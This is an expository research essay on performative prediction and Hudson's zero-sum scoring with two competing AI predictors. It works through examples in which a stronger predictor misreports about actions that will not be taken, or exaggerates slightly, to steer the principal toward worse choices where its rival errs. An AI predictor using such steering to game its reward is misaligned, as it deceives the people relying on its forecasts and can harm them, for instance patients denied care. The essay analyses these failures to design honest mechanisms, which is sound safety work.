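# Honest reporting when competing predictors are unequal

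## How two predictors are scored against each other

Performative prediction occurs when a prediction changes the outcome it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the quickest route home from a concert, and the route then jams because so many drivers follow the advice. This matters for AI safety because one proposal for using very capable systems, usually called oracle AI, is to have them only make predictions and leave decisions to people. A predictor rewarded for accuracy can do well by understanding the world, but also by nudging people towards outcomes that are easy to predict.

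*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates this with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient dies 90% of the time without the extra care and 20% of the time with it. A predictor that must give a single number scores best by answering exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care and has a 90% chance of dying. An answer closer to 90% would trigger the extra care, which would lower the chance to 20% and make the answer much less accurate.

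Hudson describes several ways a trained system could come to behave like this. It might search over possible predictions and pick the one with the highest expected score. Selection between models, in training or in the market, might favour those whose predictions happen to steer outcomes. Or a model that learned from historical data, where its predictions could not affect outcomes, might keep maximising its score once people start acting on its predictions.

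The usual first fix is to ask for conditional predictions of what will happen if the unit gives extra care and what will happen if it does not. A prediction affects the patient only through the choice of treatment, so it cannot affect the outcome once the treatment is fixed. But the principal (whoever reads the predictions and chooses) takes only one of the actions, so nobody ever checks the predictions about the others. Hudson proposes having two predictors compete and rewarding each for the margin by which it beats the other's accuracy. If they hold the same beliefs, neither can gain by steering the choice. Real predictors differ in what they know and how well they reason, but the effects of those differences are easier to follow after seeing how the scheme works without them.

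### What a lone predictor gains by lying

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a report and an outcome into a reward. Write $s(p,q)$ for the expected reward of a predictor that reports the probabilities $p$ when the true probabilities are $q$. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition, under which a rule is proper if $s(q,q) \ge s(p,q)$ for every $p$ and $q$, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p = q$. Under a strictly proper rule, only reporting the true probabilities maximizes expected reward, as long as the report does not affect the outcome.

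Most of the literature uses one of two such rules. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. With the sign flipped, it is the loss that developers minimise when they train large language models. The quadratic score, equivalent to the older Brier score, is $2p_i - \sum_k p_k^2$ when outcome $i$ occurs. A predictor that believes $q$ but reports $p$ lowers its expected score by $\sum_k q_k \log(q_k/p_k)$ under the log score and by $\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$ under the quadratic score. Both amounts are zero when the report is truthful and positive otherwise.

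Strict properness compares different reports about the same situation. Across situations, honest predictors can still expect different scores, and they expect higher ones when the outcome is more predictable. An honest predictor expects a log score of −0.69 (natural logarithms throughout) for a fair coin, −0.56 for a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time, and 0 for a certain outcome.

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, give a two-action example of this, which Hudson repeats. Action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25, and the predictor knows both numbers. The principal wants success and takes the action with the higher reported chance of it, which Othman and Sandholm call the max decision rule. If the predictor is honest, the principal takes A and the predictor expects a score of −0.69. If the predictor instead reports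 0.2 for A and tells the truth about B, the principal takes B and the predictor expects −0.56. The lie gains the predictor 0.13 and lowers the principal's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.25, and nobody discovers it because A is never tried.

Changing the scoring formula does not help much. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, combined with the max decision rule, gives a lone predictor the right incentives, so no such scheme lets the principal always take the action it would prefer if it knew the truth. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the labels "patient lives" and "patient dies" would not change the payments. An asymmetric rule can avoid this problem, but it pays more for some outcomes than for others, so the principal must say in advance how much each outcome is worth. For an AI system with a wide reach, that is a good part of the alignment problem.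 The principal could also avoid the problem by choosing at random among all the actions, including terrible ones.

### Paying for the margin

With two predictors, zero-sum scoring pays each its own accuracy score on the action taken, minus its rival's. For $n$ predictors, predictor $i$ receives

$$S_i(a,p,q) = s(p_{i,a},\,q_a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s(p_{j,a},\,q_a),$$

where $a$ is the action taken, $p_{i,a}$ is predictor $i$'s report about that action, $q_a$ is the true distribution of outcomes under it, and $s$ is any symmetric, strictly proper rule. The payments always add up to zero.

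Predictor $i$ cannot control its rival's report, so once the action is settled, the second term is a constant. What remains is an ordinary strictly proper rule, under which honesty is best whether or not the predictors are equal. The subtraction also removes the incentive to favor easy actions. Action B is easier than action A for both predictors to predict, so both get a bonus under B, and the bonuses cancel. They cancel exactly only if the two predictors are equally good at predicting each action.

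The scheme also has to say what the principal does when the reports disagree. Under the optimistic-max rule, the principal believes the more favourable report on each action and then takes the action that looks best. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson's post on the finished project, has an example with three predictors who put the success chance of an action at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6: the principal judges that action by the 0.6 alone. (The names "zero-sum" and "optimistic-max" come from Hudson (2024), in the preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules*; the published version calls them "LSS" and "ISA-max".)

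Optimism, which means believing the more favourable report on each action, stops the predictors from hiding a good action from the principal. Suppose the principal believed the less favourable report instead, and both predictors understated the value of a good action A. Neither could get A chosen by reporting honestly alone, because the other's report would still decide the matter, so the false reports would persist. Under optimism, one honest report is enough to get A chosen. Other decision rules also work for equal predictors, including averaging the two reports.

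The table shows how the scheme works in the two-action example, with the log score and two predictors who both know the true chances. Each predictor tells the truth unless otherwise stated in the table.

| Reports | Action taken | Expected scores (1st, 2nd) | Can either do better alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | A | 0, 0 | No |
| 1st says 0.2 for A | A | −0.22, +0.22 | Yes: the 1st recovers 0.22 by telling the truth |
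| Both say 0.2 for A | B | 0, 0 | Yes: either gains 0.22 by telling the truth about A |
| Both say 0.6 for B | B | 0, 0 | Yes: either gains 0.25 by telling the truth about B |

The lie that gained the lone predictor 0.13 no longer changes the principal's decision when only one of the two predictors tells it, and that predictor loses 0.22. If both tell the same lie, the decision does change, but each predictor then has a reason to deviate.

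### The theorem for equal beliefs

Hudson's main theorem generalises the table. When two or more predictors all know the true distribution for every action, zero-sum scoring with the optimistic-max rule is what the paper calls quasi-strictly proper. Honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning no predictor can raise its expected score by changing its own report while the others keep theirs. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action it would have taken if it had known the truth, and every report about that action is true. A predictor never gains by lying about the actions not taken, though it may not lose either. The theorem describes only equilibria, and Hudson sets aside the question of how predictors would find one, reasoning that honest reporting by everyone is always an available equilibrium.

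The proof begins with a lemma that in any equilibrium every predictor's expected score is zero. A predictor can always report the truth about every action. No rival can then be more accurate, whatever the principal does, so the honest predictor's expected score is at least zero. In equilibrium no predictor does worse than it could by reporting honestly, so no expected score is negative, and since the scores sum to zero, every expected score must be zero. This argument requires the predictors to share knowledge of the true probabilities, for two reasons. A predictor that doesn't know them can't fall back on reporting them. The expected scores also sum to zero only if everyone computes them from the same probabilities, since two people with different beliefs can both expect to win a bet against each other.

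In equilibrium, no report makes any action look better than the best action really is. Suppose one did. The principal would then take some action C with such an inflated report. The report on C must be false, because no action is truly better than the best one. Another predictor can then report the truth about C, if it isn't doing so already. The principal still takes C, because the inflated report still stands and the principal believes the more favourable of the two. So the honest predictor earns a positive margin, which the lemma rules out. This argument assumes that the other predictor knows the truth about C. If it sincerely shares the inflated view, nobody corrects the report.

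The proof then rules out the opposite error, a report that makes the best action look worse than it is. If one predictor understates the best action, a rival can report the truth about it, and the optimistic principal will believe the rival. By the previous step, no other action looks better, so the principal takes the best action. The rival's true report then beats the false one, giving the rival a positive margin, which the lemma forbids. This argument requires the rival to know the truth about the best action. It also depends on the previous step's condition on C, since an inflated report about another action could keep the principal from taking the best one.

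What is left is short. No action looks better than the best one truly is, and nobody runs the best one down, so the principal takes it. On that action each predictor faces a plain strictly proper rule and reports its belief. This last part does not need the predictors to agree. Each will report what it believes about an action that it is sure the principal will take, whatever the rival thinks. *But the belief is the true distribution only because the theorem assumes so.*

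Predictors have more freedom in what they report about untaken actions, but not complete freedom. In the example, suppose the second predictor says that B has a 1% chance of success, when the true figure is 25%. The first predictor can then claim slightly more than 50% for B, so that the principal takes B. The first predictor's exaggeration is less wrong than its rival's report, so it outscores its rival by roughly 0.46. Under the log score, any report on B below about 0.08 invites such an attack, and the proof has already excluded reports above 0.5. In equilibrium, reports about B can fall anywhere between those limits, so the principal learns the truth about A but only that B is no better. The first predictor enforces the lower limit by deliberately misreporting B to get the principal to take an action on which its rival is wrong. Between equals, this threat keeps both above the lower limit,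 because a predictor that knows the truth can avoid being that wrong, but a predictor that is honestly mistaken can't protect itself this way.

### No other symmetric rule will do

Zero-sum scoring depends heavily on equal beliefs, and Hudson's second theorem leaves little room for a different formula that does not. Under certain conditions, any scoring rule that achieves what the first theorem achieves must also be zero-sum. The only remaining choices are the underlying score $s$ and an added term that depends only on the rivals' reports, and that term cannot change which report is best for a predictor.

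The theorem has three conditions. The scheme must be symmetric, treating actions, outcomes and predictors alike. It must be possible to make it work for any principal whose preferences are complete and transitive (they rank every pair of prospects, without cycles). And for whichever action the principal takes, reporting honestly about that action must be strictly better than any other report. The preprint states the theorem more briefly and omits the last condition, but Hudson's post explains why it is needed. The basic definition constrains only what happens in equilibrium, so changing a zero-sum rule's payments for combinations of reports that never occur in equilibrium could produce a rule that meets the definition without being zero-sum. The published paper includes the condition in its definitions.

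Hudson proved this for predictors with equal beliefs, but the result also limits rules for unequal ones. A rule that works for unequal predictors must also work for equal ones, which are the easy case, so under the same conditions it must also be zero-sum. Because another symmetric formula would not be enough, repairing the scheme requires changing how the principal decides, which predictors are paired, what they see of each other's evidence, or the symmetry itself.

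### Knowing less and reasoning worse

"Unequal" can mean two things, and the proof fails differently for each. The first is private information, where one predictor has evidence that the other lacks, and the other may well know that. Suppose a car owner asks two mechanics what will happen if she repairs her gearbox and what will happen if she replaces it. One mechanic has looked after the car for years and remembers that it once sat in floodwater. The other has never seen the car before. The new mechanic can hedge, reason about what his colleague probably knows, and even treat the owner's final choice as a clue to what his colleague told her.

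Suppose instead that both mechanics have read the same service history and listened to the same gearbox. One hears a bearing about to fail, while the other is confident that the gearbox is healthy. This is a difference in capability. The weaker mechanic knows of no document he is missing and has no particular reason to hedge. In the terms of the proof, he still believes he is reporting the truth and expects to break even or better, so he sees nothing to correct.

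An AI forecaster that can search the web and one that cannot differ mostly in private information, while a large model and a small one given the same prompt differ mostly in capability. Many pairs will differ in both. The distinction matters because giving both models the same documents removes the difference in information but may not reduce the difference in capability.

The 2023 post that first set out the mechanism listed equal beliefs as an assumption to relax, and the closing section of Hudson's 2025 paper still does. The post on the finished project gives an example in which one of the two predictors has no information and calls every outcome equally likely whatever the action. Subtracting its score then reduces the other predictor's reward by the same fixed amount for every action, so the better predictor again has the lone predictor's reason to prefer whichever action is easiest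 to predict.

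## What the stronger predictor gains by steering

When one predictor forecasts an action better than its rival does, their bonuses for an easy action no longer cancel, and the remainder can vary between actions. Suppose the stronger predictor knows the true distribution of outcomes $q_a$ for every action $a$, while the weaker one believes it is $b_a$, and the stronger predictor knows roughly what the weaker one will report.

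### The accuracy gap

If both predictors report their beliefs and the principal takes action $a$, the stronger predictor's expected payment is

$$D(q_a,b_a) = s(q_a,q_a) - s(b_a,q_a).$$

This is the accuracy gap for action $a$. It equals what a predictor that believed $q_a$ would lose by reporting $b_a$, so a predictor loses as much from an honest mistake as from the equivalent lie.

Under the quadratic score, the truth has an expected score of $\sum_k q_k^2$ and the mistaken report has an expected score of $2\sum_k b_k q_k - \sum_k b_k^2$, so the gap is the squared distance $\sum_k (q_k - b_k)^2$. Under the log score, the gap is $\sum_k q_k \log(q_k/b_k)$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $b$ from $q$.

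When an action can only succeed or fail, the arithmetic is simplest with the single-event Brier loss $(p-x)^2$, where $p$ is the reported chance of success and $x$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the true chance is $q$, the expected loss is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The first term is noise that no predictor can avoid, and the second is the predictor's own error. The noise is the same in both losses, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the errors. If the stronger predictor reports $r$ and the weaker one reports $b$, the stronger expects to receive $(b-q)^2 - (r-q)^2$. If it reports honestly, $r = q$ and it expects $(b-q)^2$. This is half the gap under the quadratic score, which counts the same error once for success and once for failure.

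A graph can also show the accuracy gap for any proper rule. Oesterheld and colleagues rely on a theorem of Gneiting and Raftery that matches every strictly proper rule with a strictly convex function $G$, where $G(q)$ is the score an honest predictor expects when the truth is $q$. For an action with two outcomes, the graph of $G$ is a bowl. If the weaker predictor always reports $b$, its expected score follows a straight line as $q$ changes, and this line touches the bowl at $b$. The accuracy gap is the height of the bowl above that line at $q$. A lone predictor does best when the principal takes the action where the bowl is highest, while a predictor with a weaker rival does best when the principal takes the action where the bowl is furthest above the rival's line.

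The stronger predictor can't earn more than the gap on any action, because no report about an action earns more than a truthful one. It therefore prefers the action with the largest gap, whether or not that action is good for the principal. This is true even if the predictor has no stake in the outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) makes the same point about decision markets, summarising Othman and Sandholm's result that a neutral, fully informed trader may gain by getting a worse option chosen.

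Chen, Kash and colleagues gave an early example in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. In a decision market, traders take turns revising public forecasts for each action, and each trader earns the improvement in accuracy over the previous forecast. Suppose a project manager wants to hire whichever developer is more likely to finish on time, and the market currently gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert knows that the right figures are 70% and 80%. The previous forecast serves as the weaker predictor, and under the single-event Brier loss the gap is 0.01 for A and zero for B. So the expert reports 70% for A and claims that B's chance is lower than that. The manager hires A, giving up ten percentage points in the chance of finishing on time, and the expert collects the 0.01. The lie about B goes unscored because the market voids forecasts about the developer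 who wasn't hired.

That lie works because the manager uses the latest forecast. An optimistic principal would still believe the earlier 80% forecast for B, so the expert would have to claim more than 80% for A. The expert would lose more than 0.01 by exaggerating that much, which is more than the whole gap.

### From an equal rival to an ignorant one

When the predictors have equal beliefs, $b_a = q_a$ for every action, so every gap is zero and the stronger predictor gains nothing by steering. Hudson's theorem covers this case.

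At the other extreme is the uninformed rival, which gives every outcome equal odds. With $n$ possible outcomes, the gap under the log score is

$$\log n + \sum_k q_k \log q_k.$$

The sum is the expected score of an honest lone predictor, and $\log n$ is the same for every action, so the stronger predictor prefers the same actions as a lone predictor would. In the bowl picture, a symmetric scoring rule has its lowest point at equal odds. The rival's line is flat there, so subtracting the rival's score only shifts the bowl by a constant.

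In the earlier example, where A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25, the gap is 0 for A and about 0.131 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for B. The difference equals what the lone predictor gained by lying.

The stronger predictor prefers B, but that doesn't guarantee that the principal will choose it. The ignorant rival reports 0.5 for both actions, so an optimistic principal rates both at 0.5. The stronger predictor can't lower A's rating, because the principal still has the rival's report of 0.5. It also can't gain by reporting more than 0.5 for B, because its report on B would then be even less accurate than its rival's. The principal's choice therefore depends on how it breaks ties.

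A tie-break can matter a great deal, as adding an ignorant rival to Hudson's intensive care example shows. Extra care lowers the patient's chance of dying from 90% to 20%, but the rival says 50% either way. If the stronger predictor is honest, the unit gives extra care and the predictor expects 0.193 under the log score. Suppose instead it says that 95% of patients die with extra care. An optimistic unit then uses the rival's 50% for both options. If it gives extra care only when the reports put the risk of death lower with it, it withholds the care. The patient's chance of dying is then 90% instead of 20%, and the stronger predictor expects 0.368 because it told the truth about what happens without extra care.

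### A rival with one blind spot

A predictor can gain by steering even if its rival is weaker in only one area. The 2023 post that introduced the mechanism describes two systems that predict how a user will rate a film. They are about equally good, except that the second always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. The first system gains if the user watches *Pulp Fiction*, because that is the one film on which it can beat its rival.

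Suppose a user would give *Pulp Fiction* four or five stars with equal probability. The squared distance between that distribution and one that puts all its probability on zero stars is $1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5$, out of a maximum of 2. For the other films the gap is close to zero. The incentive doesn't depend on whether the user would enjoy *Pulp Fiction* more than other films, or whether the user's reaction is especially easy to predict. It disappears only for a user who really would rate the film zero.

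Under the log score the gap would be infinite, since the rival assigned zero probability to what happened. Hudson points out that reporting zero for something possible is infinitely bad under the log score but only finitely bad under the Brier score. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) gives the log score's lack of a lower bound as a reason it is less attractive for contracts. When predictors are unequal, the log score is also less attractive because it sets no limit on what the stronger predictor can gain from a single confident mistake by the weaker one.

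A smaller example, derived directly from the definitions rather than taken from a published result, shows how the stronger predictor gains from the gap between the two predictors when the principal uses optimistic-max. Action A succeeds with probability 0.6, and both predictors know it. Action B succeeds with probability 0.5, but the weaker predictor believes the probability is 0.1. The principal wants success, and the weaker predictor reports its beliefs.

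If the stronger predictor is honest too, the principal takes A. Both predictors are exactly right about A, so each has an expected payoff of zero. If the stronger predictor instead reports 0.61 for B, the principal takes B and the report is scored. The stronger predictor gains the gap on B, $(0.1-0.5)^2 = 0.16$, and loses $(0.61-0.5)^2 = 0.0121$ for exaggerating, so its expected payoff is 0.1479. The principal's chance of success drops from 0.6 to 0.5.

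| Stronger predictor's report on B | Action taken | What the stronger expects | What the weaker expects, by its own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the truth) | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0.61 | B | 0.1479 | 0.2601 |
| 0.75 | B | 0.0975 | 0.4225 |
| 0.9 | B | 0 | 0.64 |

The stronger predictor does best by exaggerating only as much as it needs to. It loses about 0.01 by reporting just above 0.6, so it can gain almost 0.15. More generally, when both predictors know the value of the best action, steering benefits the stronger predictor if the weaker one underestimates the other action's value by more than the gap between the two actions' true values. Here B's value is 0.1 lower, so steering is beneficial when the weaker predictor's belief about B is below 0.4.

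This also limits the principal's loss. As long as both predictors know the best action's value, the loss in success probability is smaller than the weaker predictor's error on the action taken. If that error is two percentage points, the principal loses less than two points. The loss can be much larger if the weaker predictor wrongly thinks B has no chance, but even then the stronger predictor can gain by steering only if B's true chance is above 0.3, because the gap can't exceed $q^2$ and the exaggeration loses it at least $(0.6-q)^2$.

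The log score has no such floor. Suppose B succeeds only 5% of the time and the weaker predictor gives it one chance in a billion. The gap on B is about 0.84, and the stronger predictor lowers its expected score by about 0.72 if it claims a 61% chance. It still comes out ahead by about 0.12, while the principal gives up a 60% chance of success for a 5% chance.

So far the stronger predictor has known exactly where its rival was wrong, but steering can also help when it only suspects an error. In a variant of the Brier example, the weaker predictor might believe 0.1 about B or might know the truth, and the stronger predictor can't tell which. By claiming 0.61, the stronger predictor loses 0.0121 in either case and gains 0.16 only if the rival is wrong, so it comes out ahead on average if the chance of an error is above about 7.6%. This favours steering wherever the rival's mistakes would be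 large, even if they are rare.

*The problem is worse if the weaker predictor also underestimates the good action.* Suppose it believes that A has a 0.3 chance, when the true chance is still 0.6. An honest stronger predictor gets A chosen and earns 0.09. If it instead reports 0.3 for A and tells the truth about B, the principal sees at most 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. The principal takes B, and the stronger predictor earns the full 0.16 without exaggerating anything. Its only false report is about an action nobody tries, so a principal who checked its record would find that all its forecasts for the actions taken were right.

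### Will the weaker predictor push the other way?

In a zero-sum contest, the weaker predictor loses whatever the stronger one wins on B, so it should try to keep the principal away from B. The 2023 post acknowledges this opposing incentive, but warns that the difference in capability, or the way the principal decides, could stop it from cancelling the stronger predictor's incentive to steer toward B.

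The last column of the table shows one way this can fail. The weaker predictor judges its prospects by its own beliefs. It thinks B has a 10% chance, sees its rival claim 61%, and expects to win 0.2601 if the principal chooses B. The more the stronger predictor exaggerates, the more the weaker one expects to win. Both predictors therefore want the principal to choose B, each expecting to gain at the other's expense, but the weaker one is mistaken.

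Suppose the weaker predictor somehow realises that it loses money on B, perhaps because it has lost before. Under optimistic-max, lowering its report on B does not help, because the principal believes the higher report and will make the same choice anyway. The lower report also worsens the weaker predictor's own score. If it reports 0 for B instead of 0.1, the gap rises from 0.16 to 0.25, and the stronger predictor's profit from claiming 0.61 rises from 0.1479 to 0.2379.

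The weaker predictor's useful defence is to report something closer to the truth about B, which it can do only if it suspects that its error is about B. If it instead exaggerates A to keep the principal choosing A, the stronger predictor can raise its claim about B as well, and it still gains from any claim below 0.9.

So the opposing incentive exists in the true payments, but it protects the principal only if the weaker predictor knows about it and can act on it effectively. In the worked example, the weaker predictor doesn't know about the incentive and has no effective way to act on it.

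### Would either predictor gain from a less predictable world?

A competitor can also profit by surprising everyone else. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* describes this incentive in prediction markets, where someone who can change an outcome gains by betting on something unlikely and then making it happen. It quotes a passage whose examples include assassination and flooding the streets with jelly beans. A system that only makes predictions can't do these things itself, but it may be able to steer the principal towards an action with surprising results.

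A reader asked in the comments on Hudson's post about the finished project whether competing predictors might try to make the world more random and harder to understand. The reply was that zero-sum scoring prevents this too, because a less predictable world hurts all the predictors equally and the effects cancel, as they do when the world becomes more predictable.

This is right for noise even if the predictors are unequal. The term $q(1-q)$ in the Brier loss is the same for both, whatever they believe, so neither gains from raising or lowering it. But an action that makes the world harder to predict may add much more error for one predictor than for the other.

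Suppose a shipping company has to choose between a quiet port and a busy one. Cargo arrives on time 80% of the time through the quiet port and 79% of the time through the busy one, and both predictors know this. They forecast whether each cargo will arrive on time and whether customs will inspect it, and the scheme adds up their Brier losses on the two questions. Customs inspects half of all cargoes at the busy port and none at the quiet one.

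If the busy port picks cargoes for inspection by lottery, both predictors give each cargo a 50% chance of inspection. The busy port is far less predictable, but the gap between the predictors is zero, so the stronger one has no reason to prefer that port. Now suppose the inspections follow a complicated pattern that only the stronger predictor has worked out. It knows which cargoes customs will inspect, while the weaker one still gives each a 50% chance, so the stronger predictor gains 0.25 per cargo. To get the busy port chosen, it only has to claim that 81% of cargo arrives on time there, which lowers its score by 0.0004.

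The stronger predictor is steering towards a port where it can predict inspections perfectly and the weaker predictor can't. It would gain nothing if the inspections were random to both, but it gains a great deal when they look random only to its rival. The shipping company loses only one percentage point of punctuality here because the choice was close. In other cases, the inspections themselves might be the main expense, and a principal that looked only at punctuality would miss it.

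The reply about unpredictability therefore holds only when the stronger predictor's accuracy advantage is the same for every action. The stronger predictor then receives the same payment whatever the principal does, so it gains nothing by steering. This condition is weaker than requiring both predictors to have equal beliefs.

But the scoring rule can affect whether the gap is the same for every action. Suppose the weaker predictor's estimate of the chance of success is always ten percentage points too low. Under the single-event Brier loss, the gap is 0.01 for every action. Under the log score, it is about 0.02 when the true chance is 50% and the weaker predictor says 40%, but about 0.17 when the true chance is 11% and the weaker predictor says 1%. The stronger predictor therefore has no preference between these two actions under the Brier loss, but under the log score it clearly prefers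 the action that is unlikely to succeed.

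## How the decision rule limits or enlarges steering

The accuracy gap determines which action the stronger predictor prefers the principal to take, while the decision rule determines whether the predictor can get that action taken and how much accuracy it must give up to do so. Under optimistic-max, the predictor often has to exaggerate how good its preferred action is, and it is then scored on that exaggerated prediction.

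A principal may want a different rule. Hudson notes that optimism can be hard to commit to because it means throwing away half of the predictors' information when they disagree.

### Three other rules

Under mean-max, the principal averages the reports on each action and takes the action with the best average. Under random-max, the principal picks one predictor at random and takes the action that predictor rates highest. Under the disagreement-seeking rule, the principal takes an action on which the reports differ, if there is one, and otherwise takes the action that looks best.

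Hudson proved that all three work with zero-sum scoring when the predictors have equal beliefs, but their guarantees differ. Two terms from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describe the difference. A conditional forecast is observationally correct if it is right about every action that has some chance of being taken, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the rest.

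Under mean-max and random-max, as under optimistic-max, the forecasts are observationally correct in equilibrium. Under the disagreement-seeking rule, they are also counterfactually correct, because the only equilibrium is honesty about every action. If one predictor lies about an action and the other doesn't, the principal takes an action on which they differ, and the liar loses. If both tell the same lie, either can win by telling the truth.

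The mean-max result requires that the principal's ranking of two prospects not change when both are mixed with the same third prospect, which is true of anyone who maximises expected utility. It also requires exactly two predictors, because one predictor has to be able to cancel out the other's lie about the best action. Suppose there are three predictors, and action A succeeds 60% of the time and action B 55%. All three report 0 for A and the truth about B. Even if one switches to reporting 1 for A and 0 for B, the averages are 0.33 for A and 0.37 for B. The principal still takes B, so no predictor can gain by correcting the lie.

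### The same weak rival under each rule

In the earlier example, A succeeds with probability 0.6, which both predictors know. B succeeds with probability 0.5, but the weaker predictor believes the probability is 0.1. The weaker predictor reports its beliefs, and payments use the single-event Brier loss. The table gives the stronger predictor's best reports under each decision rule, derived here from the definitions rather than taken from a published result.

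| Decision rule | Stronger's report on A | Stronger's report on B | Action taken | Stronger's expected payoff | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic-max | 0.6 | 0.61 | B | 0.1479 | 0.5 |
| Mean-max | 0 | 0.51 | B | 0.1599 | 0.5 |
| Random-max | just under 0.55 | just over 0.55 | A or B, equally likely | 0.0775 | 0.55 |
| Disagreement-seeking | 0.6 | 0.5 | B | 0.16 | 0.5 |

Under mean-max, the stronger predictor's report of 0 for A lowers A's average to 0.3, and its report of 0.51 for B raises B's average to 0.305. The principal takes B, so the large lie about A is never scored, and the stronger predictor loses only 0.0001 for its small exaggeration about B.

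Under random-max, the principal follows the weaker predictor half the time and takes A, so a lie about A does get scored. The stronger predictor has to rank B above A while staying close to the truth about both. It loses least by reporting about 0.55 for each, with B slightly higher. It then loses 0.0025 whichever action the principal takes, and gains the 0.16 only half the time.

Under the disagreement-seeking rule, the stronger predictor doesn't need to lie. The predictors agree about A and disagree about B, so the principal takes B.

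### How much the principal can lose under optimistic-max

If there are only two outcomes, the principal's loss under optimistic-max can't exceed the weaker predictor's errors. This bound, also derived from the definitions, assumes that the weaker predictor reports its beliefs, and that the stronger one knows the truth, knows what its rival will report, and maximises its expected payment under the Brier loss.

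Let $a^*$ be the best action and $c$ the action the principal takes. For any action $a$, let $q_a$ be the true chance of success, $b_a$ the weaker predictor's report, $r_a$ the stronger predictor's report, and $e_a = |b_a - q_a|$ the weaker predictor's error.

The stronger predictor can always expect a payment of at least zero by reporting honestly. Its payment for steering the principal to $c$ is $e_c^2 - (r_c - q_c)^2$, so steering is never worthwhile if the predictor has to exaggerate by more than $e_c$. The weaker predictor's report on $c$ is also off by $e_c$, so the more favourable of the two reports can't be higher than $q_c + e_c$.

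The best action, meanwhile, looks at least as good as the weaker predictor says it is, because an optimistic principal ignores any lower report. So it looks no worse than $q_{a^*} - e_{a^*}$. The principal takes $c$ only if $c$ looks at least as good, which gives

$$q_{a^*} - q_c \le e_{a^*} + e_c.$$

The loss can come close to this limit. Suppose A succeeds 70% of the time and the weaker predictor predicts 60%, while B succeeds 41% of the time and the weaker predictor predicts 61%. If the stronger predictor reports honestly, the principal takes A and the stronger predictor earns 0.01. If it reports 60% for A instead, the principal takes B and the stronger predictor earns 0.04. The principal then loses 29 percentage points, and the weaker predictor's two errors add up to 30.

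The bound fails under the log score. In the earlier one-in-a-billion example, the weaker predictor's error was only 0.05, but the principal lost 0.55. The bound can also fail in a single case if the stronger predictor only suspects that the weaker one is wrong about B, because it may then exaggerate B when the weaker one is right.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives an older result of the same kind for a single expert with a personal stake in the decision. It derives bounds for the case where the decision maker relies on the expert but doesn't fully know that stake. The bounds depend on how uncertain the decision maker is, how sharply the expert's net score curves (which determines how much the expert loses by lying), and the decision maker's own utility function. With two unequal predictors, the accuracy gap plays the role of the stronger predictor's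 stake.

### How an error of 0.01 can cost 0.4

Mean-max has no such bound. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.9 and both predictors know it. B succeeds with probability 0.5, but the weaker predictor reports 0.49. The stronger predictor reports 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so the averages are 0.45 and 0.495. The principal takes B and loses 0.4 in success probability because of an error of 0.01.

The stronger predictor gains only 0.0001 from this, and a training process might never find so small a reward. But the predictor loses nothing by it, since the report on B is true and the report on A goes unscored. Under optimistic-max, the stronger predictor would have to report more than 0.9 for B, losing 0.16 to gain 0.0001. Under random-max, it would lose about 0.04 on average to gain 0.00005.

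The stronger predictor can halve any action's average by reporting 0 for it. So if the weaker predictor is nearly right about every action, the stronger one can steer the principal to any action more than half as good as the best one. The weaker predictor's error determines how much the stronger one earns, but has almost no effect on how much the principal loses.

Random-max limits the loss because the principal follows the weaker predictor half the time, so it can still take the best action. With two actions and a weaker predictor that ranks them correctly, the definitions imply that steering is worthwhile only if the difference between the actions' true values is less than about 1.4 times the weaker predictor's error on the worse action. The principal takes the worse action only half the time, so its expected loss is less than about 0.7 times that error. But the principal also follows the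 weaker predictor half the time when that predictor ranks the actions wrongly.

Giving the better predictor more weight makes steering easier. If the stronger predictor's report counts for 90% of the average, reporting 0 for A lowers A's average from a true 0.9 to 0.09, which almost any action can beat. If a random-max principal follows the stronger predictor 90% of the time, the lie about A is scored only one time in ten. At a weight of 100%, both rules become the max rule with a single predictor, which is the problem the second predictor was meant to solve.

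Discarding extreme reports doesn't help either. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) found that a truncated mean, which drops the most extreme reports before averaging, is optimal under one measure of loss when some experts are adversarial. But with two predictors, dropping the highest and lowest reports leaves nothing to average.

These examples qualify a claim in Hudson's work. The preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* states that if a small amount of noise is added to a report, optimistic-max and mean-max will at worst lead to a nearly optimal action. The published version limits this to "reasonable preferences". The claim is plausible for noise alone. If both predictors report their beliefs in the 0.9 and 0.5 example, the averages are 0.9 and 0.495, and the principal takes A. But the claim can fail when one predictor knows about the other's error and exploits it.

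Hudson found no major change in a toy environment after replacing optimism with averaging, but this result doesn't settle the matter. The competing predictions came from a single network, so neither side had a lasting advantage. The simulated principal also gave every action some chance of being taken, so a lie about A would sometimes have been scored.

### If the weaker predictor responds strategically

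So far the weaker predictor has reported its beliefs whatever its rival does, but in the 0.01 example it has a strong reason to lie. It knows that A succeeds 90% of the time, so if it expects its rival to report 0 for A, it can win 0.81 by getting A chosen. To do this, it can truthfully report 0.9 for A and falsely report 0 for B. The averages are then 0.45 for A and 0.25 for B, so the principal chooses A and the weaker predictor's lie about B is not scored.

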